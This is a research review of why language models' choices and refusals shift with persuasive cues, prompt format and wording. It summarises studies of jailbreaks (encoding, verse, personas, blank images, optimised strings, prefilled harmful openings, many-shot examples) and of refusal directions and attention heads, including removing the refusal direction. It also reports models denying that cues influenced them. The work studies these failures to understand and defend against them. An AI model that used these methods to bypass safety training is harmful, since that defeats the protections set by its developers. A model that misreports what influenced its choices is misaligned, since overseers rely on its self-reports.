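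In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families to choose between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save. They added cues that favoured one option or the other, including the user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result and three example choices. On average, a cue shifted the choice by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the test without a cue changed the results by 1 to 2.5 points.

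Reasoning weakened the effect of social pressure (the user's preference, emotional appeals and role-play) but strengthened the effect of example choices. It reduced the effect of social pressure by about 65%, measured in log odds, in the task about saving people, but by only 5% to 26% in a second benchmark, which tests for social bias. It more than tripled the effect of the example choices in both tests. This may be because the models, in their written reasoning, often dismissed social pressure as a bad reason for a decision but treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task.

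The PNAS results fit this pattern loosely. The cue closest to an example, a question the model had already answered, produced the largest lift, and praise produced one of the smallest. The comparison is only suggestive, because Blandfort and colleagues asked for forced choices and did not study refusals.

Some cues also backfired. In the task about saving people, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, as did 10.5% in the bias benchmark. When a cue favoured one group, models often reasoned about fairness and chose the other. This matches Meincke and Shapiro's remark that newer models react against tactics they detect.

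When Blandfort and colleagues asked models about their choices in the backfiring cases, 78% of the answers correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials may be true. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 65%, up to 50 of every 65 such choices might have happened without it. But a model that always denies the influence will be wrong in at least 15 of those 65 cases, so asking a model is a poor way to find out whether a cue affected it.

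### Where the susceptibility comes from

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They think the most plausible explanation is that models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers. Post-training could then reinforce these patterns, because human raters reward polite and cooperative replies.

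Post-training could also be the main cause, with human text only teaching models to recognise the cues. Post-training clearly affects how strongly models respond. Kumar and Chopra cite one study in which training on synthetic data reduced sycophancy, and another in which training models to be warm made them agree more with false beliefs. But training models to be generally agreeable does not easily explain why praise was one of the weakest cues in the PNAS experiment, or why some cues backfire.

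Another possibility is that a cue changes what the request means. In the pilot's control prompt for unity, the user said that few people understood them and then asked the model to insult them. Only 2% of replies did so, compared with 19% for the bare request, and in the published example the model responded with sympathy. In that context, the request looks like a sign of distress. In the control prompt for social proof, the user asked for an insult after mentioning a study in which only 8% of models had complied. Compliance was still 90%, and raising the figure in the prompt to 92% added just 6 points. Something that both versions shared, perhaps the mention of a study or the user's statement that the insult was fine, accounted for most of the increase over the bare request.

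The same explanation applies to several of the larger effects in the main experiment. An earlier chemistry question makes the next one look like part of a lesson, and a remark about what students commonly do suggests coursework. Praise and the effort behind a set of notes reveal much less about why someone wants an answer, and those two cues raised compliance by only 7 points each. This is weak evidence because each principle had only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that much of the 16-point increase in compliance came from inferences about the situation and a smaller part from social pressure itself.

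These inferences may come from human text, where the purpose of a question affects whether people answer it. So a cue could sway a model both because the model learned from human text and because the cue changes what the request means. An experiment could more directly answer the separate question of whether post-training creates the response or only changes its strength.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan in an interview that a model is more likely to comply when told about a survey of people, while a survey of AIs has no effect. We would expect this from training on human text, which has many examples of people following other people's opinions and very few of people following a poll of AIs. However, the interview gives no figures, and the pilot's 6-point rise came from a claim about other language models.

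A comparison of base and post-trained models would be more informative. Researchers could put the same matched prompts to both versions of a model, with the base version continuing a written dialogue, and calculate for each

logit p(comply | cue) − logit p(comply | control),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). Log odds are better than percentages here because post-training makes refusals much more common and so changes the base rate. If the two results were about equal, pretraining alone would be enough to produce the effect. If the base model's result were near zero, post-training would be the more likely source.

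None of these persuasion and framing experiments includes a base model. The closest evidence is an informal check on the base model Pythia 12B, which refused far more often when given a short description of a polite assistant. Context can therefore strongly affect refusal without any post-training. But that description was about the assistant, while the cues in these studies are mostly about the user or the request.

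The choice of base model would also affect the answer. Recent ones may have picked up the behavior of post-trained models from chatbot transcripts. Older ones such as Pythia don't have this problem, but a weak model may miss a subtle cue, as Geng and colleagues suspect of Mistral-7B. If an old base model did not respond to a claim of kinship, that could mean pretraining does not teach the response, or that the model was too weak to learn it.

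## Why does a model refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another?

Rewording a prompt can change a model's reply even when the new wording adds no social cue or information about the user. This effect is hard to isolate in refusals, because the new wording may also make the request seem safer. Questions with a known right answer avoid this problem. If only the layout of such a question changes and the model gives a different answer, the layout caused the difference.

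### Harmless questions in different formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested how a prompt's format affects accuracy in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. On 53 tasks, such as sorting short passages into categories, they changed only the layout of the prompt (the capitals in a label, the punctuation after it, or the letters and numerals that marked the options). With ten formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, in LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to format. How well a format worked on one model did little to predict how well it worked on another.

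Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the others. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared probability scoring with a judge model that reads the whole reply. It put school science questions to Gemma 2 in 12 different templates. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points with probability scoring and half a point with the judge. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found that, in 140,000 replies from four models, differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the reply.

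A model's average score can stay stable across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. When people checked Gemma 2's replies to 50 of the science questions, they found that it had answered 14% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On a set of much harder science questions, the figure was 48%. Similarly, a model could refuse equally often under two wordings but refuse different requests in each.

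Layout makes little difference to newer models until the task gets hard. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to find facts about fictional places in long documents laid out in four ways. Recall was nearly perfect in every layout up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that it fell sharply, and the gap between layouts reached 48 points for one model. No layout was best for all models. Close to their limits, the models mostly declined to answer. In a second experiment, no model followed every rule in a list of 80, whatever the format.

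So format, like the persuasive cues, matters most when the outcome is in doubt.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation for why refusals depend on wording. It proposes two causes, both in how developers train assistants.

The first reason is competing objectives. Developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An instruction about style may look harmless yet rule out the phrases the model usually uses to refuse, so that it must break an instruction it would normally follow in order to refuse. Wei and colleagues tried instructions of this kind with 32 forbidden requests, and GPT-4 answered 25% of them. When they reversed the instructions, for instance by telling the model to consider apologising,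 it answered none. The effect therefore depended on what the instructions demanded, not just on the presence of extra text.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining. Pretraining text includes poems, court records, dozens of languages, stories in the past tense, exam papers and computer code, and a model learns to handle requests in all these forms. Safety training uses far fewer examples. If most of them are direct questions in plain English prose, the model may learn to refuse such questions without learning to refuse the same requests in other forms.

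Wei and colleagues took their 32 requests from the safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic, ran the models at temperature 0, and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer after each kind of change.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Verse | 12% | 12% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 6% |
| Encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |
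| Computer encoding for request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Unrelated requests added | 44% | 47% |

Each request accounts for about three percentage points, so each model answered only four requests in verse. In the plain wording, one model answered one request and the other answered none. These are too few answers to show much about verse. The effect of genre also depended on the model. GPT-4 answered more than a third of the requests in the encyclopedia format, and Claude answered none.

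The encoding is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 answered 34%, so the weakness appeared along with the ability to read the encoding. But when only the request was encoded and the reply was in ordinary text, the rates fell to 9% for GPT-4 and 0% for Claude, so unfamiliar input was only part of the cause. Encoded refusals are presumably rare in all kinds of training text, so the models may not have learned a pattern for writing them.

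Training a model on one kind of adversarial prompt helps it resist that kind. Claude v1.3 almost always refused prompts that asked it to play a harmful character, though such prompts worked well on GPT-4. It also refused a harmless question framed the same way, and other changes to a prompt could still get past its refusals. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods tested worked on Claude v1.3, and at least one worked on GPT-4.

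Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. The causes can overlap. For example, a request for an unusual output format is an instruction that competes with refusal, and safety training may not cover requests in that form.

### Do the models of 2026 still show this?

GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 date from early 2023, so their rates do not apply to current assistants, but the models that researchers have tested since still have the weakness. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that changes that a model resists individually can still succeed in combination. The size of the effect is uncertain for translation into languages with little training text, because Nguyen and colleagues' results depended heavily on the scoring rule.

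The best recent evidence is for the effect of layout. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, made up of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Each model was given each question in its original form and again as an open question, with the options removed. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions, Llama far more often than Qwen. They almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions that Llama usually refused in open form, and they answered those questions correctly in multiple-choice form about as often as the rest. The paper also cites tests of 14 models by Chen and colleagues (2026), in which forced-choice versions of harmful requests got past refusal in models that consistently refused the open versions.

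Choosing a letter reveals less than writing an explanation, so some of the difference in refusals may be reasonable. But much of it probably doesn't reflect a judgement about risk, because the instruction to reply with a letter determined whether the model answered, wherever it appeared in the prompt.

One possible reason is that models learn from human writing, where an exam question with four lettered options is answered with a letter and almost never with a refusal. A model that predicts such text well will be unlikely to refuse a question in that format. But post-training seems to add to the effect. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Góral and colleagues that gave models only wrong options, and base models declined to choose more readily than post-trained ones. If the exam format alone were responsible, the base models should have been at least as likely to choose a wrong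 option.

### The refusal direction

The two causes that Wei and colleagues give both concern training. Other researchers have looked inside trained networks to find where a change of wording stops a refusal. Most of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

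They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to reply. Then they subtracted one average from the other, as in the method for persona vectors:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions.

Each combination of layer and token position gives one such vector. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions and called it the refusal direction.

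Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0). Removing this direction from an activation of (5, 3) leaves (0, 3). Adding r to a harmless activation of (1, 3) gives (5, 3), whose first number matches the harmful average. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

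Removing the direction throughout the network greatly reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on most tests of ability, so refusal seems fairly separate from the models' other abilities.

Both interventions need access to the network's internals, which users of a hosted assistant don't have. But every prompt also changes the activations. If the account is right, a wording that produces less of this component should be refused less often.

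Epifantsev and colleagues compared open and multiple-choice versions of questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused. They measured how closely the model's activations aligned with the refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The questions scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 as multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from layer 11 in the open form but stayed near zero in the multiple-choice form, where the model selected an answer letter between layers 15 and 18.

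They then switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the choice of letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a refusal's first word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore competes with refusing, but refusal remained unlikely, so these heads account for only a small part of the suppression of refusal. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

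### More than one direction

Later work found that more than one vector can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 for regions of activation space in which every vector controls refusal, and found cones with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of all vectors made by combining up to five perpendicular directions in any non-negative amounts.

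Models also refuse for different reasons, such as danger, missing information, or a task they cannot perform. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals by nearly the same amount, including refusals of harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, from citing a policy to asking for missing details.

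When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all the categories suppressed refusal broadly. Arditi and colleagues' vector is thus useful for controlling safety refusals in these models, but it describes refusal as a whole poorly.

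### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal itself or a concept such as "harm" or "danger" that would normally lead to refusal. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They got the harmfulness direction by taking the difference of means at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction by doing the same at the formatting tokens that follow. *Minionese* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a model can still represent an input as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

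*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both directions to compare three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows how each kind affected the activations before the model wrote anything.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting in other words | Suppressed | Active |
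| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Two of these rows fit Wei and colleagues' causes quite well. Under a persona, the model detects the harm, but something else in the prompt outweighs refusal, as competing objectives would predict. With computer code, the model does not detect the harm, which is how mismatched generalisation would appear inside the model.

The rewritten requests are harder to explain, because the model answered them even though the refusal direction was active. Something else must also affect whether the model refuses. A rewrite may change the request as well as the wording, by asking for something milder.

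The signals returned once the model began to write the harmful answer. Over the first 32 tokens, the activations for persona framing and for rewritten requests looked like those for ordinary harmful text on both directions. For computer code they rose only part of the way. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is writing. This may be too strong, because they found their direction for harmful replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it could partly reflect the subject matter. The result does show that, as the model continued its answer, its activations contained information that could have supported a refusal.

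Adding an image can also lead a model to answer a request that it recognizes as harmful. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept images along with text. Adding a blank image to openly harmful requests raised their success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%. In the model's activations, the harmful requests it answered formed a group separate from both harmless requests and refused ones. Many of the answers contained safety warnings, so the model had presumably recognized the danger. Nothing obvious in human writing explains why a blank image would make an answer more likely, so the cause is more likely to be how developers added vision to the language model.

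### Unreadable strings

Strings of tokens that no person would write are the hardest case to explain by training on human text. An automated search can find strings that look like random words, code fragments and punctuation but make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, regard these answers as faults in the network's simulation of the assistant, because no believable character would become more helpful after reading gibberish.

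Arditi and colleagues studied one such string in Qwen 1.8B. Across 128 harmful requests, adding random tokens left the refusal direction strongly active, while adding the optimised string reduced it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the text of the request, but with the string present they drew largely on the string. This is consistent with a fault, because the part of the network that should respond to the request was responding to something else. However, this analysis covers only one string in one small model.

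Other experiments suggest that the strings are less meaningless than they look. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for strings that would make a model continue as it does after an ordinary prompt. They used 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, and a small model trained on children's stories. The strings relied on nouns, punctuation and tokens that are rare in training text. Some kept traces of the original prompt. The replacement for a sentence about a boy called Tom contained his name, and the one for a sentence about a printed picture included words for display, colours and page.

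Small classifiers could easily distinguish the unreadable strings from ordinary prompts using the model's activations. But when Melamed and colleagues disabled the features that best separated the two, the model's performance on both fell about equally in most layers, so the strings don't seem to depend on a separate pathway. The experiment shows only that unreadable text can carry ordinary content, because the strings were not jailbreaks.

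Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, connect such content to refusals. They found strings that made a model answer in a harmless style, either a numbered list or verse, and then added them to 520 harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, the list string produced lists on 87% of harmless prompts and got answers to 67.8% of the harmful requests. The verse string produced verse on 88% of harmless prompts but got no harmful answers. In the more weakly aligned Mistral-7B, the verse string got answers to 66.8% of the harmful requests. Some strings optimised for harmful answers also gave answers to harmless prompts a visible style, and one made more than half of them look like a program in BASIC.

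So a string can both carry a learned style and defeat refusal, although the failure of verse in Llama 2 shows that carrying a style is not enough. These results also don't prove that the style causes the model to stop refusing. A plain request for a numbered list would be the natural control. If it defeated refusal as often as the string does, the style would be a sufficient explanation, but if it rarely did, the string would have to have some effect beyond the style.

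Evidence from the network's internal connections is weaker still. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, isolated the connections in Llama 2 7B that produce a compliant reply to adversarial strings. The most important parts drew on the system prompt, the request and the string together, which they interpret as support for competing objectives, but a malfunctioning network could show the same pattern. Disabling these connections for the first token of the reply raised the refusal rate to 80% on one set of prompts, but starting the reply with a random token was enough to produce a rate of 30%.

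"Fault" and "meaningful feature" are partly answers to different questions. A model has learned patterns such as lists, programs and names from human text, and a string may activate them. No writer ever used this particular string that way, so it activates them because of how the network happens to encode its input.

### How much can human writing explain?

Training on human writing best explains the effect of rewording when a reader would recognise the new version as a different kind of document, such as an exam paper or an encyclopedia article. For encoded requests, it explains only why the model can read them. It explains very little about the effect of blank images or why one unreadable string works better than another.

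The closest thing to a numerical estimate comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small base models of one billion parameters, three for each of 25 selections of pretraining text. The three models for each selection differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Every base model then went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which gave 150 models. Each model replied 20 times to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated how closely the two models' rates of non-refusal agreed from prompt to prompt, corrected for sampling noise.

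| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same text, in different runs | 0.811 |
| Different text and different runs | 0.779 |

If a model's rate on each prompt is a sum of independent parts, the correlation between two models equals the share of the variation that comes from the parts they have in common. Under that assumption, about 78% of the variation is common to all the models, 3% comes from the selection of text, 17% from random differences between pretraining runs, and 2% from the order of the safety examples.

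Human writing may account for more than the 3%, because all 25 selections are ordinary pretraining text and the effect of anything they have in common is part of the 78%. But the 78% also includes the effect of the safety data, which was the same for every model, and of differences in how blatant the requests are. For these models, the content of the training text can therefore explain at most about 81% of the variation in which adversarial prompts succeed, and probably a good deal less. At least 17% comes from the run itself. Repeating a run with the same seed on different hardware produced a model that agreed with the original barely more than a model trained with a new seed did.

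Whether two models share a pretraining run matters more when their responses are compared in finer detail. Chang and colleagues took 1,212 of the prompts, each of which combined one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests, and subtracted the average effect of every template and every request. The remaining differences showed whether a particular template worked on a particular request. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation between models by 0.525 after the subtraction, compared with 0.210 before it. The broad ranking of wordings may therefore owe much to the text and to safety training, while many individual successes result from chance features of a single network.

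The selection of text accounted for 49% of the differences between models in how often they failed to refuse, though with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). This figure doesn't cover which prompts made them fail.

All of these models are far smaller than current assistants, and the strongest systems may agree with one another more or less than these models do. Some results from testing a single model are still likely to be specific to that model. When two of these models came from different pretraining runs, the same template worked best on both in 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when the models differed only in the order of their post-training examples.

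## How do the first words of a reply and the earlier turns steer what follows?

A change in a prompt's wording first affects the opening words of the reply. Those words then become part of the text the model is continuing, so they affect every later token. Earlier turns of a conversation affect the reply in a similar way, because the model conditions on them too.

### The trajectory of a reply

People usually finish an answer once they have begun it. A recipe that has listed its ingredients goes on to the method, and a letter that opens "We regret to inform you" usually goes on to a rejection. When a model has learned this pattern, the first words of its reply will strongly influence the rest, even if that opening was unlikely and was sampled by chance.

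Suppose a model opens its reply to some request with a refusal 98% of the time. Unwanted content follows 95% of its compliant openings and 0.1% of its refusals. The overall chance of unwanted content is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 2%.

If a new wording lowers the share of refusing openings to 60%, the chance becomes

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 38%.

The new wording changed how the reply opens but not what tends to follow each opening. A developer could lower the total chance of unwanted content again by making refusing openings more common, or by training the model to switch to refusing after a compliant opening. If unwanted content followed only 5% of compliant openings, the total chance under the new wording would again be about 2%.

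### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how replies open and has little effect on what follows. They call this shallow safety alignment. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusals.

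The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. The researchers then wrote the first words of a refusal into each reply and let the base model continue. The rate of harmful replies fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on which words they used. Pretraining had evidently taught both models to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making those few opening words likely.

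To find out where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers to the same instructions and computed the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token:

D = Σ p_chat × log(p_chat / p_base),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. If there are only two options and the chat model gives a refusing first word 98% where the base model gives it 30%, D is about 1.09. The measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next word much as the base models did.

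An average over many tokens could hide a few places where the chat model would have stopped giving a harmful answer. A more direct test is to start the reply with part of a harmful answer and measure how often the model continues it. The table gives the share of harmful results for the Llama chat model before and after the researchers' proposed remedy.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original chat model | After recovery training |
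|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The original model's rate of harmful results levels off at 57%, so it still avoided a harmful result in over 40% of cases. Most of the protection is shallow, but some of it goes deeper.

To remedy this, Qi and colleagues trained the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They used 256 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. In half of the training draws, the refusal followed a fragment of a harmful answer up to 100 tokens long. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The training also helped against attacks that don't directly alter the reply. The success rate of attacks using optimised strings fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. In a comparison of general answer quality, the model's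 win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In the recovery examples, a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal begins with no transition, so the text isn't coherent as prose. This helps explain why normal training lacks such examples. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. Reward training scores the model on its own replies to harmful requests, which nearly always open with a refusal, so it rarely penalizes what the model would have written after a different opening.

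A fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that the opening of a reply matters. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

One explanation is that training raises a token's score less when the model already expects that token. If the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.98 for the first word of a refusal with a probability of 0.02, but 0.01 for a later word with a probability of 0.99. If the base model can already finish a refusal, it learns almost nothing from the later words.

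In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume that the base model gives each later token of a reply a probability close to 1. They prove that training on demonstrations or preference pairs, in small enough steps, leaves these later probabilities close to the base model's.

Their measurements support a weaker version of the claim. In the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both harmful answers and refusals, but only to around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text, where several words may fit. But at that probability, training still pushes on later tokens with about half the maximum strength, and a reply has many of them. The theorem therefore gives a better account of why training favours the opening than of how strongly it does so.

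*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another possible reason. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that produce them receive contributions from many terms of the training loss. If either explanation is right, adding more ordinary refusals to the training data would have little effect on the later part of a reply.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

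Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, searched two older open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the parts that keep a reply going or stop it. They used pairs of prompts that contained the same text, arranged slightly differently. The models usually refused one arrangement but continued the other much more often.

The researchers first used path patching. They ran the model on both prompts, copied the output of one attention head from the complying run into the refusing run, and held everything else fixed. If the next-token probabilities shifted noticeably, that head helped carry the difference between the two prompts. Their published formula fits a swap in the opposite direction, but the later tests don't depend on the direction. Only a few heads, in the middle and late layers, had a large effect.

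They then set the output of each of the ten most influential heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if zeroing it made them rarer. Finally, they multiplied the outputs of selected heads by five. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered under the arrangement that favours continuing.

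| Benchmark | Unchanged | Three safety heads × 5 | Three continuation heads × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Multiplying activations by five could disrupt a network in many ways, so a comparison with other heads matters. Deng and colleagues made this comparison for a related method that strengthens the safety heads' influence on each token and subtracts the continuation heads' influence. The method lowered the rate from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. The same procedure with random heads lowered the rates only to 24% and 53%.

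The safety heads function differently in the two models. When the researchers switched them off in Llama, the share of harmful instructions it identified as harmful fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, the share stayed at 97.1%, so its safety heads seem to affect whether it refuses but not whether it recognises harm. The term "safety head" therefore describes a head's effect on the reply, not how the head produces that effect.

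The models could write only 32 tokens in the experiments, so the experiments mostly measure how replies begin. Deng and colleagues interpret the result as a conflict between a drive to continue the text, learned in pretraining, and defences added by safety training. That is plausible, but they did not look for continuation heads in a base model.

### Where refusal fails in small models

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) includes tests of base models, but most of its experiments use post-trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Kwon began each reply with a short agreeable opening and let the model continue. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Larger models refused more often, at 24% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15% for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

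The small models complied even though their activations represented the requests as harmful. A probe scored harm from the activations at the end of each request. The requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered had an average score of 0.975, about the same as those it refused. The opening of the reply comes after that point, so it could not have affected the score.

To locate the failure, Kwon added the direction that represents harm back into the activations at different positions in the reply. Adding it over the opening and the next seven or so tokens restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as often as adding it everywhere (41%). Adding it over the remaining tokens restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength. A fuller intervention, which added the average difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying to the early part of the reply, restored refusal in 74% of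 cases. A random vector of the same size restored none.

An agreeable tone was not enough to cause the failure. When the opening agreed to write a poem instead, none of the continuations contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the original opening.

Kwon compared a post-trained model with a base model by blocking attention from the early tokens of the reply to the opening. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 51% to 18% in the post-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 64% to 25% in the base version, while the rates in the control were 50% and 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model showed the same pattern. A base model has no safety training for the opening to defeat, so most of the opening's effect seems to come from ordinary text continuation. Post-training mainly affected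 what happened once attention to the opening was blocked, when the post-trained model shifted more probability to refusing than the base model did.

These replies continued for only 18 tokens after the opening, so even their "late" part is within the first sentence or two. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model might reverse course a paragraph later.

### Many examples in the context

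A long run of earlier exchanges can steer a reply as its own first words do. If an assistant has answered every question so far in a transcript, the next turn will probably contain an answer too. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how this effect grows with the number of examples, using models such as Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. With n examples of the unwanted behaviour in the context, the average of −log p for an unwanted reply followed a power law:

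C × n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is the level that remains no matter how many examples there are. For a yes-or-no question with C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the unwanted answer has a probability of about 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 78% after 256. If safety training doubles C, it takes four times as many examples to reach the same probability. If training instead reduces α to 0.1, 256 examples raise the probability to only about 10%.

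Anil and colleagues found that safety training, whether on demonstrations or with rewards, made unwanted replies rarer when the prompt contained no examples. But it barely changed α, the exponent that sets how quickly such replies become more likely as examples are added. This held even when they trained the model on harmless replies to prompts containing up to ten bad examples. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes such training as merely delaying the effect. Altering the prompt before the model processed it worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

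Performance on harmless tasks also followed power laws, which suggests that the models used the same ability to learn from context in both cases. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a higher α on many tasks, so they learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples. Examples from a single topic unrelated to the final request failed, but examples from many unrelated topics worked about as well as matching ones. This fits the Bayesian account, because a varied set is better evidence that the assistant in the transcript answers everything.

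*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the power law again in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the mechanism cannot be identified from the formula alone, because Arora and colleagues found that a Bayesian formula and several others fitted similar curves about equally well.

Developers also use small numbers of examples to make models safer, with less predictable results. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three example exchanges, either harmless or showing a refusal, to two kinds of safety instruction. Role instructions tell the model that it is a safe assistant, and task instructions tell it that its task is to answer safely. The researchers conclude that examples weaken task instructions but strengthen role instructions, for which they report average gains of about two points on AdvBench.

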